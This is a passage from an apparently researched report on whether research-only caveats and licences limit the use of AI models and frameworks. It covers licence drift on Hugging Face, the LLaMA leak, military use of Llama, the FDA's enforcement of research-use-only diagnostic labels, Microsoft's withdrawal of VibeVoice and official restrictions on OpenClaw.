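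The older tables were built for conventional software and have no rules for clauses such as a ban on military use, so they miss most conflicts with AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues added those rules and found 128,568 conflicts. Of these, 109,214 arise when an application with a permissive licence uses a model with an AI-specific one. Without that group, the conflict rate would be 5.3%, close to the EU figure.

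The 35.5% therefore depends on whether those 109,214 links break the model's licence. Jewitt and colleagues found that AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the developer licenses the application's own code differently. On this reading, a developer may use the MIT licence as long as the repository also includes the model's terms. Only 995 of the 513,561 licence entries the scanner found for the repositories were AI-specific, so the model's terms were almost never included.

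It is less certain that every developer had to include them. Code that calls a model by its Hugging Face name usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it, so the repository may not contain a copy of the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the versions before Gemma 4, require everyone who uses the model to follow the agreement, but only those who distribute it must give recipients a copy of the terms. A developer who has published only the model's name can argue that they distributed nothing. Licences define distribution differently, so some of the 109,214 links are probably breaches and others probably aren't.

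### Dropped terms and forbidden uses

If a student published a travel planner that calls a Llama model and put the whole repository under the MIT licence, Jewitt and colleagues would count a conflict because the student's files omit the ban on military use. They would count it even if nobody had used the planner for military purposes. An arms manufacturer that kept a complete copy of Meta's licence with its targeting software would pass the same check.

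Because the terms are missing, a company that later finds the planner and sees "MIT" may assume that the licence covers everything in it, and build a product that Meta's terms forbid. The risk is greater with non-commercial models, because businesses can break those terms through normal commercial use. Jewitt and colleagues found 8,980 links from a non-commercial model to a permissively licensed application. Many of those applications may never make money, but their developers are offering other people a permission they had no right to grant.

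A release's documentation can omit the restrictions it inherits. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces the terms of a set of Kurdish speech models. Their developers started from F5-TTS, a speech generator with MIT-licensed code but trained weights restricted to non-commercial use. They also used audiobooks under permissions that ruled out derivative works. Neither the model card nor the dataset card mentions that the release inherited these limits. Someone who checked only the F5-TTS code licence would think commercial use was allowed.

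Researchers would have to look at what applications do to find out how many people make a forbidden use of a model. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for this are "severely lacking". A code scanner can detect a licensed model in a project, but it is much worse at detecting whether the project uses that model for harassment or surveillance. The best evidence is probably still the study by Arshid and colleagues, who looked at what projects did with their models. Their sample is far smaller than the 362,424 links, but the study measures something closer to use.

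### Attribution as a baseline

Developers might drop a use restriction because they want to break it, or because they never think about the model's licence. Permissive licences help to distinguish these explanations, because they require little more than including the licence text and copyright notice. Developers gain little by omitting them, so a missing notice is more likely due to neglect than defiance.

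*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit by Jewitt's group, followed 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both a full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 121 of the applications (5.75%) contained the model's notice. Application developers did not generally neglect licence documents, since 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications in the audit had complete ones of their own.

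The 5.75% is close to the 6.7% for non-commercial terms, which suggests that neglect accounts for most of the loss. But the two figures measure different things. In 2025 the researchers compared types of licence, whereas for the 2026 audit they searched each application for the exact wording of the model's notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals. A developer who credited the model in other words would therefore count as having dropped the notice. As before, an application that only calls a model by name may not have been required to include a notice.

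The 0.4% for AI-specific licences is well below this baseline, so some developers may be knowingly defying the terms. The low figure would also be expected if developers overlook the model's licence and nobody picks an AI-specific licence for their own code by chance. Publishers often make the neglect worse, since 95.8% of the 4,077 permissively labelled models in the audit lacked the full licence text for developers to copy.

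Most of the conflicts also look avoidable. Jewitt and colleagues wrote a program that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one option for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. A compatible licence would help a developer who had picked MIT out of habit, but not one who wanted to do something the original licence forbids. However, Chae and colleagues point out that the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, forbids adding restrictions to works derived from the licensed code. A developer who builds such a work with a use-restricted model may have to break one licence to obey the other.

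### From one model to the next

Restrictions last longer when people adapt one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones were adapted from others. In 85% of 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model adapted from it, both had the same licence label.

The difference from Jewitt's 0.4% is large, but the two steps are not much alike. A fine-tuned model contains an adjusted copy of its parent's weights, so its maker almost certainly knows where it came from. It is usually hosted on the same platform, with the same kind of licence label. An application is mostly the developer's own work, often hosted on another website, and the model may be one of dozens of dependencies.

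When licences did change, they tended to change in one direction. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. Google's Gemma licence came first, followed by two versions of the Llama licence, and most of the last few were copyleft or Creative Commons licences. Models under the Gemma licence most often changed to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain none of Gemma's restrictions.

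The order is a statistical fit, not a clean scale of strictness, so the 84% figure is not the share of changes that loosened the terms. MIT comes before the Llama 3.3 licence, for example, and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence comes after Apache-2.0. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of being sued. That is plausible, but habit would produce much the same pattern, because many developers use MIT or Apache-2.0 for everything.

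Google has since dropped the licence at the top of that list, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache-2.0 in April 2026. Google said at the time that people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. It presented the change as a way to spare developers from "prescriptive terms of service". According to McDuff and colleagues, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then returned to restrictions. A developer who works with several versions of such a model has to track which terms apply to each.

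### The leak of LLaMA

Labels show only whether people copied the terms. The history of Meta's Llama models gives some idea of what people did when they could read the terms.

Meta's first version of LLaMA was about as close to a research-only release as a downloadable model can get. On 24 February, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a non-commercial licence for research. Meta would decide case by case whether to give access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. It said the purpose was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

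The control on copying failed almost at once. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that someone on the message board 4chan posted a file that let anybody download the model. Meta's takedown requests took a user's GitHub repository offline but could not stop the copies from spreading. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, a 2023 letter published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, two US senators complained that Meta's vetting seemed minimal and that the full model had appeared online within days. They said people had already used it to write profiles and hold conversations on the dating app Tinder.

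LLaMA's non-commercial term still affected developers after the weights leaked. Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, wrote in April 2023 that three chat models built on LLaMA (Stanford's Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala) were available only for non-commercial research. Although anyone could get LLaMA's weights by then, Together AI and its partners recreated its training data from public sources, 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), so that they could train a similar model for commercial use. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, observed that many projects had used LLaMA as a foundation despite its licence, and that there was plainly strong demand for an openly licensed alternative.

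Databricks, a data software company, had a similar problem. Many of the open chat models of that spring had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use those answers to compete with it. VentureBeat quoted Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, as saying that the whole community had been "tiptoeing around this". Thousands of Databricks employees wrote more than 15,000 examples, and the company used only those to fine-tune an EleutherAI model into Dolly 2.0. Dolly 2.0 was much less capable than the best models of the time, but customers could sell products built on it. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed Alpaca, Koala, Vicuna and GPT4All as models that businesses still couldn't use.

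These two cases are among the best evidence that a use restriction can change what a company does. Both companies had access to a usable model and paid to replace part of it. Databricks did so because of a ban on building competing models, even though Henderson and Lemley think this type of term is the most likely to fail in court.

There are reasons to be cautious about this example. Both companies sell services to businesses and stood to gain from announcing a model free of legal worries, so they might have built one anyway for the publicity. The restrictions stopped these companies, and probably many of their customers, from using particular models, but didn't stop commercial use of chat models in general, since the companies found a way round them within weeks.

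### Military use of Llama

Meta's later licences allowed much more but still forbade some uses, including military ones. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, describes two papers on military uses of Llama 2 despite that ban. In one, six Chinese researchers, including two from institutes under the army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, presented ChatBIT, a tool they had built on Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence. In the other, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

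The restriction seems to have survived copying, since the ChatBIT team named the model it had used and Meta's ban was public. Meta's director of public policy said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also called the role of one outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was already spending on AI. Meta was unlikely to succeed in suing researchers at a Chinese military academy, and the story doesn't mention any attempt. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, used the case to argue that such bans are hard to enforce once a model has been released. Meta later updated the policy that had initially prohibited military uses, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*.

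Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice-president called "a drop in the ocean". The case shows that people built a military tool from a model whose terms forbade it, but not that an army relied on it. It is public only because the researchers published their work, and anyone who wanted to hide a forbidden use could have chosen not to publish.

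### A restriction that stopped a use

The clearest example of a restriction stopping a use comes from Civitai, a website where people share image-generation models and can run them on the company's servers. In July 2025 Stability AI announced a new policy banning sexually explicit content from 31 July. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its image generator, along with 563 models and add-ons that users had made from them (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). It also removed the explicit images that people had made with any of these, fewer than 6,000, and barred new ones.

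Civitai wrote that it had looked for alternatives up to the deadline and acted to "remain compliant". It clearly would have preferred to carry on, so its decision, unlike those of the careful companies discussed earlier, can't be explained by its own preferences.

However, the restriction worked only on Civitai's own servers. The 563 derivatives stayed available to download, and although Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also covers people who run the models on their own machines, nobody can see what they make. Civitai also gave up fairly little by complying, since it said that few people had ever used the 563 derivatives. The older and more popular Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL were unaffected, so anyone who wanted explicit images could switch to those.

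Like Databricks and Together AI, Civitai is a known company with a business to protect, and Stability AI could easily have found it and taken it to court. The corporate teams that VentureBeat reported had moved from Gemma to Qwen or Mistral because of Gemma's licence were in the same position. In each case the restriction mostly diverted people to another model. I know of no documented case of a licence clause stopping an anonymous user of a downloaded model.

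### Frameworks with no clause to lose

Most of the drift statistics don't apply directly to agent frameworks, because a framework under MIT or Apache-2.0 has no use restriction to drop. The audit of models suggests that many people who repackage such a framework won't keep its licence notices.

A copy can lose the caveat, and here the evidence on model cards is more useful than the evidence on licences. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the cards of models derived from it, and that around 30% of the derived models' cards contain a phrase saying that software generated them. A carefully written warning could easily be lost when a derived model's card is produced. Frameworks may keep their warnings more reliably, because a fork includes the README.

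A deployer who connects an MIT-licensed framework to a Llama model is still subject to Meta's terms for the model. Chae and colleagues include models that work together in agent systems among the downstream uses that model licensing has to address. Hosted models raise the same issue. In a preliminary count, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of repositories that use a proprietary model service have a permissive licence, but a repository's licence doesn't determine what the service's terms allow. A deployer who reads only the framework's licence could miss the only binding limits on the agent.

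A publisher could put "research only" into a framework's licence instead. Judging by what has happened with model licences, established companies would mostly respect the restriction, often by switching to another framework. Developers further down the chain of copies would often lose the licence text without noticing. Someone determined to use the framework secretly could do so with little trouble.

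## Did research-use-only labels keep tests out of clinics?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a research-only notice on diagnostic tests, whereas nobody enforces the research notices on agent frameworks. Companies that sell kits, chemicals and instruments for laboratory research label them "For Research Use Only" (RUO), and the FDA can inspect those companies, block their imports and ask a court to seize their goods. Laboratories still used the products on patients, often by a route that the FDA tolerated for years, even though a research-only notice should be most likely to work where a regulator can enforce it.

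### What the label is worth to a seller

An in vitro diagnostic product is a test, or part of one, for examining blood, saliva or other samples outside the body. A company usually needs FDA clearance or approval before selling one for use on patients. It must also follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events.

Under section 809.10(c) of the FDA's regulations, a product in the laboratory research phase can carry the research-only sentence instead of the usual detailed labelling, provided the company doesn't present it as an effective diagnostic. Meeting that section also helps the product qualify for an exemption from the rules on studies of unapproved devices. For that exemption, researchers must not take samples in risky ways, and nobody may diagnose a patient with the product without confirming the result by an established method. A product that meets both sets of conditions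 can ship without premarket review, and according to the FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Commercially Distributed In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2011), its maker doesn't have to follow the agency's manufacturing-quality rules.

The label is therefore worth a lot of money to a diagnostics company, which has a reason to print it even on a product it expects hospitals to buy. A publisher who writes "research prototype" in a README gets nothing comparable in the United States, because the framework didn't need approval.

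The research phase can also last indefinitely. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA accepts the label on research equipment, such as an instrument for finding a gene linked to a disease, as long as the maker doesn't intend it to produce results for clinical use. Such an instrument never has to become an approved test. It works equally well on DNA from patients and research volunteers, so whether a sale is lawful depends on the seller's purpose.

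The FDA calls "Not for use in diagnostic procedures" a warning, although it sounds like an order to the laboratory. The duties in the agency's guidance fall on whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. If a hospital technician reads the label and tests a patient with the product anyway, the guidance provides no penalty for the hospital.

### How research kits reached patients

Research-use-only products usually reach clinics through laboratory-developed tests. *FDA Warning Letter Marks Significant Shift in Enforcement of Laboratory Developed Tests* (Watkins, 2024) describes these as tests that a single laboratory designs, validates and performs, and can't sell, transfer or license to anyone else. The FDA long held that it could regulate these tests but chose not to, a policy called enforcement discretion. A separate federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA),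 regulates the quality of the laboratories' work.

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, sells a research-only kit that measures a protein in blood. A university buys it to study a disease, which is the intended use under the rule. A hospital laboratory buys the same kit, tests it on samples with known results, writes a procedure and starts reporting patients' results to doctors. The hospital now has a laboratory-developed test that uses Tarn's kit. If Tarn advertised only to researchers and didn't help the hospital, it has probably followed the rule, even though its kit is now used in patient care.

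Laboratories seem to use research-only kits in clinical tests often. *FDA and RUO* (2024), a post on the diagnostics policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy, calls it "a commonplace" for laboratories to validate the kits and use them this way. The FDA wrote more cautiously in 2011 that laboratories sometimes did this and that many manufacturers, importers and distributors knew. Nobody appears to have counted how often it happens, which would be hard because laboratories didn't have to apply to the FDA before offering such tests.

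There is less evidence that research-use-only tests harmed patients than that clinics used them. In both the draft and final guidance, the FDA said it was concerned that research products have unproven performance and may vary from batch to batch, and that patients don't know when a doctor is relying on one. Neither document includes an example of an injured patient. The faulty batch of cancer tests described below is better evidence of risk, but it is not a documented case of injury either.

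There is a case for letting hospital laboratories use research-only kits on patients. A laboratory that validates a kit has professional staff and is responsible for its results, so its own checks could replace the FDA's. For a rare condition, there may also be no approved test to buy. But the laboratory validates only the kit it has, and the seller, exempt from the manufacturing rules, can ship a slightly different one later.

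### The 2010 letters

The FDA's first well-known dispute over a research-only component concerned genetic tests sold to the public. In June 2010 it wrote to Knome, Navigenics, deCODE Genetics and 23andMe, telling them that their tests were medical devices it had never reviewed. BioCentury's *FDA reviewing personal genetic testing kits* (2010) reports that the FDA also wrote to Illumina, whose DNA-reading chip 23andMe and deCODE used. Illumina sold the chip for research use only, but the FDA objected that the company was knowingly supplying it to 23andMe. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *Illumina Receives FDA Letter Regarding Research-Only Array* (2010), the FDA told Illumina that the chip needed premarket approval for clinical use in these businesses.

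Much like the publisher of an agent framework, Illumina made a component that other companies turned into a product for the public. The FDA did not treat that fact or the research-use-only label as decisive, because Illumina knew what its customers were doing.

The customers couldn't rely on their tests counting as laboratory-developed. The FDA (2010) wrote to deCODE that it had not developed and used its test in a single laboratory, had obtained parts other than basic reagents from other manufacturers, and was sending collection kits directly to consumers. deCODE claimed on its website that the test could find twelve common genetic variants and interpret their link to breast cancer, and the FDA worried that people would make medical decisions on that basis.

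FDA official Alberto Gutierrez told Newsweek that the agency acted because the companies' claims had recently become more specific. That suggests marketing prompted the letters more than the research-only chip did. The FDA's *Letters to Industry* lists a sixth recipient, Pathway Genomics, and its *Letters to Manufacturers Concerning Genetic Tests* lists 14 more companies.

The FDA's letter to deCODE asked for a prompt response, offered a meeting and threatened no penalty. More than three years later, on 22 November 2013, the FDA sent 23andMe a formal warning letter about its saliva kit and genome service (Gaffney, 2013, in *FDA*). The 2010 letters had not taken that service off the market.

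### Should a seller answer for what it knows?

Between those two letters to 23andMe, the FDA and the diagnostics industry argued over how responsible a seller is for the way customers use its products. In the 2011 draft, the FDA proposed that a company should not sell research-only products to a laboratory it knew was using them to diagnose patients. A company that learned of such use should halt those sales or meet the full rules for diagnostics. The FDA would also treat sales to a clinical laboratory as evidence against the research-only label if the seller "knows, or has reason to know" that the laboratory was using the product in diagnosis.

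In Tarn's case, if a sales representative had seen the kit next to patients' samples at the hospital, the company would have had reason to know the hospital was using it on patients. Tarn would then have had to stop selling to the hospital or start an approval process that could take years.

Companies objected that the draft made them police their customers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*. Critics also saw it as a large expansion of the FDA's power because it judged companies by how people used a product as well as how the companies marketed it. A bill introduced in Congress in August 2013 would have limited the FDA's ability to stop sales to users known to disregard the label, but the House had not passed it by that November, according to RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory specialists. The rest of the draft was less contentious.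 Mullen and Gibbs (2013), in *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only*, wrote that most of its restrictions were consistent with what many diagnostics companies already did.

The FDA received 55 sets of comments and revised its draft guidance. The final version, issued on 25 November 2013, dropped a company's knowledge of misuse as a ground for enforcement, according to Citeline's *Knowledge Is Not Enough For Enforcement In FDA's Final Research-Use Dx Guidance*. The FDA instead looks for the seller's "objective intent", which it infers from all the circumstances of the sale.

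Advertising that mentions diagnosis is an obvious sign that a company intends its research-only products for clinical use. A less obvious sign may be that a company makes only research-only products, but its sales staff routinely call on clinical laboratories that do no research. A company may also show clinical intent by suggesting that laboratories validate its kit and offer it as their own test, or by helping them do so. Repairs and general technical support are fine, and instructions on mixing and storing chemicals usually are too, but advice on what a result means for a patient is not.

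Under this text, Tarn can keep selling to the hospital as long as it does nothing to encourage the hospital's use. A cautious company might also make customers certify that they will follow the label. The FDA treats such a certificate as one factor, but the company remains responsible for its own conduct.

The draft guidance dealt better with a company that takes repeat orders from a laboratory it knows is testing patients, since that company profits from the use its label forbids. The final guidance gives the company a reason not to ask questions. But the draft conflicted with the FDA's tolerance of laboratory-developed tests, because the agency would have let a laboratory run such a test while telling suppliers to stop selling the ingredients. In *Final FDA Guidance on RUO, IUO Products Raises Compliance Concerns for Labs* (2015), G2 Intelligence expected that even the final guidance, though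 aimed at manufacturers, might affect laboratories.

### Agena's customer stories

Agena Bioscience, a genetic testing company in San Diego, sold an instrument called MassARRAY and a set of chemicals, the colon panel, for finding mutations in colorectal tumours. Its labelling and website carried the research-only sentence. An FDA investigator visited in June 2023, and the FDA issued a warning letter, *Agena Bioscience, Inc* (2024), on 21 March 2024.

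Most of the evidence came from Agena. Its director of regulatory affairs and quality told the investigator that the company sold the products to firms that analysed patients' samples for diagnosis. Shipping records showed deliveries to clinical testing laboratories, and the user guide explained how to interpret the reports. Agena's website featured customers who used the instrument to screen newborns in Illinois and to profile tumours at a hospital system, and it linked to the colon panel's product page. The FDA concluded that the disclaimers were inconsistent with this evidence and that Agena intended the products for clinical diagnosis.

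According to the letter, Agena also had FDA clearance for an older clotting-disorder test that ran on a different instrument. It had stopped selling that test and had since marketed only the research-only system, which the FDA had not reviewed.

The same inspection revealed that Agena had told customers in June 2021 that some lots of the colon panel lacked an ingredient in one well, which could make the test miss three mutations. Agena told them not to use results for those mutations and promised a corrected mix. One notice went to a hospital in Texas. The FDA objected that Agena had never reported the correction to the agency, as makers of clinical devices must. In a hospital, a missed mutation could have affected a patient's treatment, not just research data, although the letter contains no finding that it did.

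### DRG's certificates

A year later, the FDA considered whether a customer's signature protects the seller. DRG Instruments, in Marburg, Germany, makes kits that measure the hormone cortisol in saliva. It sold one version for diagnosis and another for research only. After a four-day inspection in November 2024, the FDA's *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025) explained why the agency thought the research version was really for patients.

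On its website, DRG advertised patient-friendly measurement, easy sampling "in babies and kids" and uses such as diagnosing disease. The instructions covered when to avoid eating or brushing teeth before giving a sample. According to customer records, DRG sold to several clinical analysis companies, and the FDA found no indication that they also did research.

DRG showed the investigator letters in which customers accepted that the kits were only for research, but admitted that one customer had not supplied a letter. The FDA gave the letters little weight because the customers' websites strongly suggested that they tested patients. That seems reasonable, since signing let customers buy kits they wanted and their claims were easy to check online.

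The research and diagnostic versions had the same measuring range, up to 30 nanograms of cortisol per millilitre of saliva. The FDA had cleared an earlier diagnostic version in 2005 with a range up to 80 nanograms. It warned that the narrower range could produce wrong results in patients with high cortisol, and that doctors might then miss Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder. In 2017 it had told DRG that the changed diagnostic kit needed a new clearance, and had begun blocking its import. DRG still had no new clearance at the time of the 2025 letter. The FDA did not find that DRG had used the research label to get round the block, but a company could do so.

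These two letters also qualify the 2013 compromise. The FDA had dropped the rule that knowing about misuse is enough, yet in both cases it listed sales to clinical laboratories as evidence, and its evidence against Agena began with the company's admission that it knew. Discoveries in Health Policy remarked in 2024 that the agency had rarely used shipping records as its main proof. Because the FDA also cited marketing and instructions in both cases, neither letter settles whether sales alone would be enough, so a company like Tarn would still be taking a small risk.

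### How often the FDA acted

Research-use-only labels did not often keep tests out of clinics. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin wrote in the National Law Review's *What to Watch* (2025) that Agena's warning letter was the first to a maker of research-only products in more than five years. DRG's letter came a year later and surprised them because they had expected the new administration to leave the subject alone. There is no full public tally since 2013, but there have been at least two such letters and probably not many more.

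The FDA seems to have published no warning letter about a research-only diagnostic in 2026. The nearest case that year involved Physitemp Instruments, which sells implantable temperature probes. According to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), the FDA raised concerns about how the company had validated the probes' sterilisation. Physitemp answered that its customers used the probes mainly in general laboratory research and not on people, but this did not satisfy the FDA. Although Physitemp's answer was a claim about use rather than a research-use-only label, the agency treated it with similar suspicion.

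Suppose that 100 companies (an invented number) sold research-only products to clinical laboratories in a way that broke the rule. Two letters in almost eight years would give each company about a one in 400 chance of getting a letter in a given year, low enough that a compliance officer would put other risks first.

Even an unlikely letter can deter companies if its consequences are severe. DRG, a German manufacturer, faced a block on importing the kits into the United States, which would mean losing the whole American market for them. Agena faced possible seizure, an injunction and fines if it did not act. Law firms also publicise each letter, so many companies hear about a single inspection. Watkins concluded from Agena's case that companies should not put the research-only label on products designed for sale, and said start-ups commonly sell products labelled this way to others because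 these products need less validation.

The FDA gave Agena and DRG 15 working days each to reply, but there seems to be no public account of whether they stopped selling to clinical laboratories, applied for clearance or just rewrote their websites. Rewriting a website would cost the least and remove much of the evidence. DRG's record since 2017 does not suggest that a warning letter quickly leads to an approved product.

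### What the 2025 ruling left in place

In April 2024, five weeks after the Agena letter, the FDA tried to close the laboratory route with a rule that expanded its definition of a diagnostic product to include products made by laboratories. Laboratory-developed tests would have had to undergo premarket review and meet the FDA's quality standards. Tarn's hospital customer would have been responsible to the FDA for its test, regardless of the kit's label.

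A federal court in eastern Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, the same month the FDA wrote to DRG. The agency did not appeal by the 30 May deadline, so the ruling stands. Sellers' duties didn't change, and in September 2026 the FDA still listed the 2013 guidance as final. Laboratories can still build tests from research-only materials, but suppliers may not encourage them to.

Because the FDA cannot regulate the laboratories' tests, it has more reason to watch the suppliers. The Sheppard Mullin lawyers thought the DRG letter might be part of an effort to preserve some protection for patients this way. In January 2026 the agency also published warning letters to four sellers of HIV self-collection kits, which were not research-only products (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA warns HIV test distributors, supplement firm, and OTC drugmaker*). Discoveries in Health Policy's *Blocked from Regulating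 LDTs, FDA Still Fights "Collection Devices"* (2026) quotes the letter to one seller, GeneTrace, which had already received a letter in March 2025 and had not applied for authorisation since.

The FDA's remaining powers are strongest over physical products that companies ship to customers, such as collection kits and boxes of reagents.

### Comparing a test kit with free code

| | Research-only test kit | Free agent framework |
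|---|---|---|
| Who releases it | A company with premises and staff | A company, a volunteer or an anonymous account |
| Who has a copy | Customer lists and shipping records | Download counts, usually without names |
| Who can look inside | FDA investigators, who interview staff and collect records | Anyone can read the code, but no inspector visits the publisher |
| How to stop supply | Import blocks, seizure, injunctions | The publisher can withdraw the code, but copies remain |
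| How to report a fault | A notice to each customer who bought the batch | A notice on the repository or during installation |
| What the label earns | Exemption from premarket review and most other controls | Very little |

The customer list matters most, both to regulators and to suppliers who need to warn users about a fault. When Agena found its faulty lots, it could write to the laboratories that had them. Anthropic had no such list for its SQLite sample server, so it could not have written to the people who had copied the flawed code.

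Laboratories also have to reorder research-only kits as they use them up, and the seller or a customs officer can stop each order. Someone who has downloaded an agent framework once can run it for years and install it on a hundred machines, so blocking further downloads does little about existing deployments.

Hosted services are more like diagnostics, because the provider can cut off a customer, much as Illumina could have stopped supplying 23andMe. NemoClaw is in between because NVIDIA began collecting usage reports from installations, though a report that an agent is running doesn't show who is running it or why.

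The incentives also differ. Tarn earns money on each kit the hospital orders, so it gains directly from use that its label forbids. A volunteer who publishes a framework earns nothing when a bank deploys it, so has less reason to write an insincere warning. Companies that give away a framework to sell cloud services or model access have incentives more like Tarn's.

### Which parts of the diagnostics record carry over

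Those companies can use the FDA's list of evidence as a checklist. Under it, the drug company's testimonial for AutoGen and the customer results NVIDIA published for NemoClaw would count against the caveats, as customer stories did against Agena. A deployer needs no legal power to apply the checklist, and European law already uses some of the same evidence to determine an AI system's intended purpose.

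The FDA's rule applies directly to some AI software. The 2013 guidance lets companies distribute research-only diagnostic software to people for use in research. Watkins warned that AI tools for detecting or diagnosing disease are very unlikely to qualify as research-only products or laboratory-developed tests if a company sells them to others. A publisher whose "research" agent reads patients' scans for a paying clinic could therefore be in Agena's position. The US has no equivalent rule for general-purpose frameworks.

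The DRG case is a reason not to rely on a tick-box. If a publisher required every user to confirm "I will use this software only for research" before downloading, it would collect thousands of confirmations, and some people would stop and think. But an anonymous click is weaker evidence of how someone will use the software than the individual letters DRG's customers signed. Those letters went to a company that knew the customers' names, and they still didn't match what the customers advertised.

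A clinical laboratory that ignores a research-only label is still legally required to show that its test works. Companies that deploy agents have no real equivalent to this requirement, so one that ignores a README disclaimer may test its agent thoroughly or not at all. Patients therefore have some protection even if the label doesn't keep a test out of clinics, but a framework's publisher can't assume that anyone downstream will check the agent.

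The label may still have an effect, because the two letters come from a public record that includes only companies that got caught. That record leaves out any company that obtained approval so it could advertise to hospitals, and any laboratory that chose an approved kit because the alternative was labeled "research". Mullen and Gibbs's remark that many companies already followed most of the draft's limits suggests that the rule shapes how sellers behave, at least in public. Research-only labels on agent frameworks would have even that modest effect only if someone had the power to hold publishers to them.

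## Which measures changed deployment?

The research-only label had a modest effect even though the FDA could act against companies that misused it. For AI tools, publishers, platforms and governments have used stronger measures than notices, such as withdrawing software, telling organisations not to install it, changing its default settings and controlling who may download it. Few of these measures affect copies that people already have.

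### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Microsoft released its speech generator VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. It can turn a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers, imitating voices from sample recordings. The research-only caveat was in the README and model card, but the MIT licence allowed almost any use.

According to the model card, which VibeVoice Community preserves, Microsoft also had the model add a spoken disclosure, such as "This segment was generated by AI," and an inaudible watermark to every audio file. Microsoft said it logged requests to look for abuse, though it is hard to see how that could have covered copies running on other people's computers.

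On 4 September Microsoft deleted the larger of its two speech models from Hugging Face and took down the GitHub repository. It restored the repository the next day without the code, saying it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe those uses or say how many it had found, but it acknowledged, less than two weeks after release, that its caveat had failed to prevent them.

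In its first statement, which VibeVoice Community also preserves, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Public code could hardly meet that condition. In the statement now on GitHub, Microsoft says only that it removed the text-to-speech code.

Volunteers already had copies. VibeVoice Community published backups of the models and of code that was about two days old, and on 6 September it promised unofficial code for training the model further. Microsoft had listed example training code as a future task, so after the withdrawal volunteers were developing the tool without Microsoft's oversight. Someone also put the code on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, so anyone can install it with one command. The MIT licence permits all this, so Microsoft had no restrictive licence to cite, as Meta did when it asked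 websites to remove LLaMA.

The caveat survived better than might be expected. The package description on PyPI still includes Microsoft's advice against commercial or real-world use without further testing. On Hugging Face, a copy of a copy of the larger model still has the full list of out-of-scope uses. It was downloaded only three times in a month, but there are other copies, and nobody seems to have totaled their downloads.

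The withdrawal probably stopped some casual users, who would have followed Microsoft's links or tried its online demonstration, but it can't have done much to stop anyone who searched for a copy. It was also incomplete. Microsoft's README marks the demonstration as disabled but still links to the smaller speech model's weights.

Microsoft restricted voice customisation in the software of its next speech generator, released that December, and asked people who wanted more to contact the team. It then added preset voices in nine languages and 11 English styles, which gave users more choice without an easy way to clone a particular person. This seems a better response to voice cloning than another sentence in the model card, although Microsoft has not said how many people asked for custom voices or whether anyone got round the limit. The README still describes the models as for research and development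 only, even though the VibeVoice speech recogniser became part of Transformers, a library that many companies use, in March 2026.

### Official warnings and company bans

China's government warned of OpenClaw's security risks in February 2026. On 11 March, it barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to CyberDesserts, and told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. The restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks.

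A state bank can inspect its own computers and discipline its staff, so the order probably led to some removals. No figures seem to be public, and internet scans can't provide them because they mostly find rented cloud servers, not office laptops.

OpenClaw use continued on the cloud servers. Censys found roughly 6,500 or more exposed instances on Alibaba's cloud in January, and CyberDesserts found about 12,000 at the end of March. The January search missed some panels, so the true increase was probably smaller. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were also subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw, which probably weakened the warning's effect.

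Singapore issued advice on using OpenClaw but did not ban it. On 14 May, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a case study, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), which drew on the experience of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA advises against using the open-source version in mission-critical settings, such as core production systems or those that handle sensitive data. For other uses, it recommends a separate device or cloud server, accounts created only for the agent, and human approval of payments and other irreversible actions. It says the system should enforce that approval, since an agent may not retain an instruction in its prompt. It also suggests testing the limits by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do.

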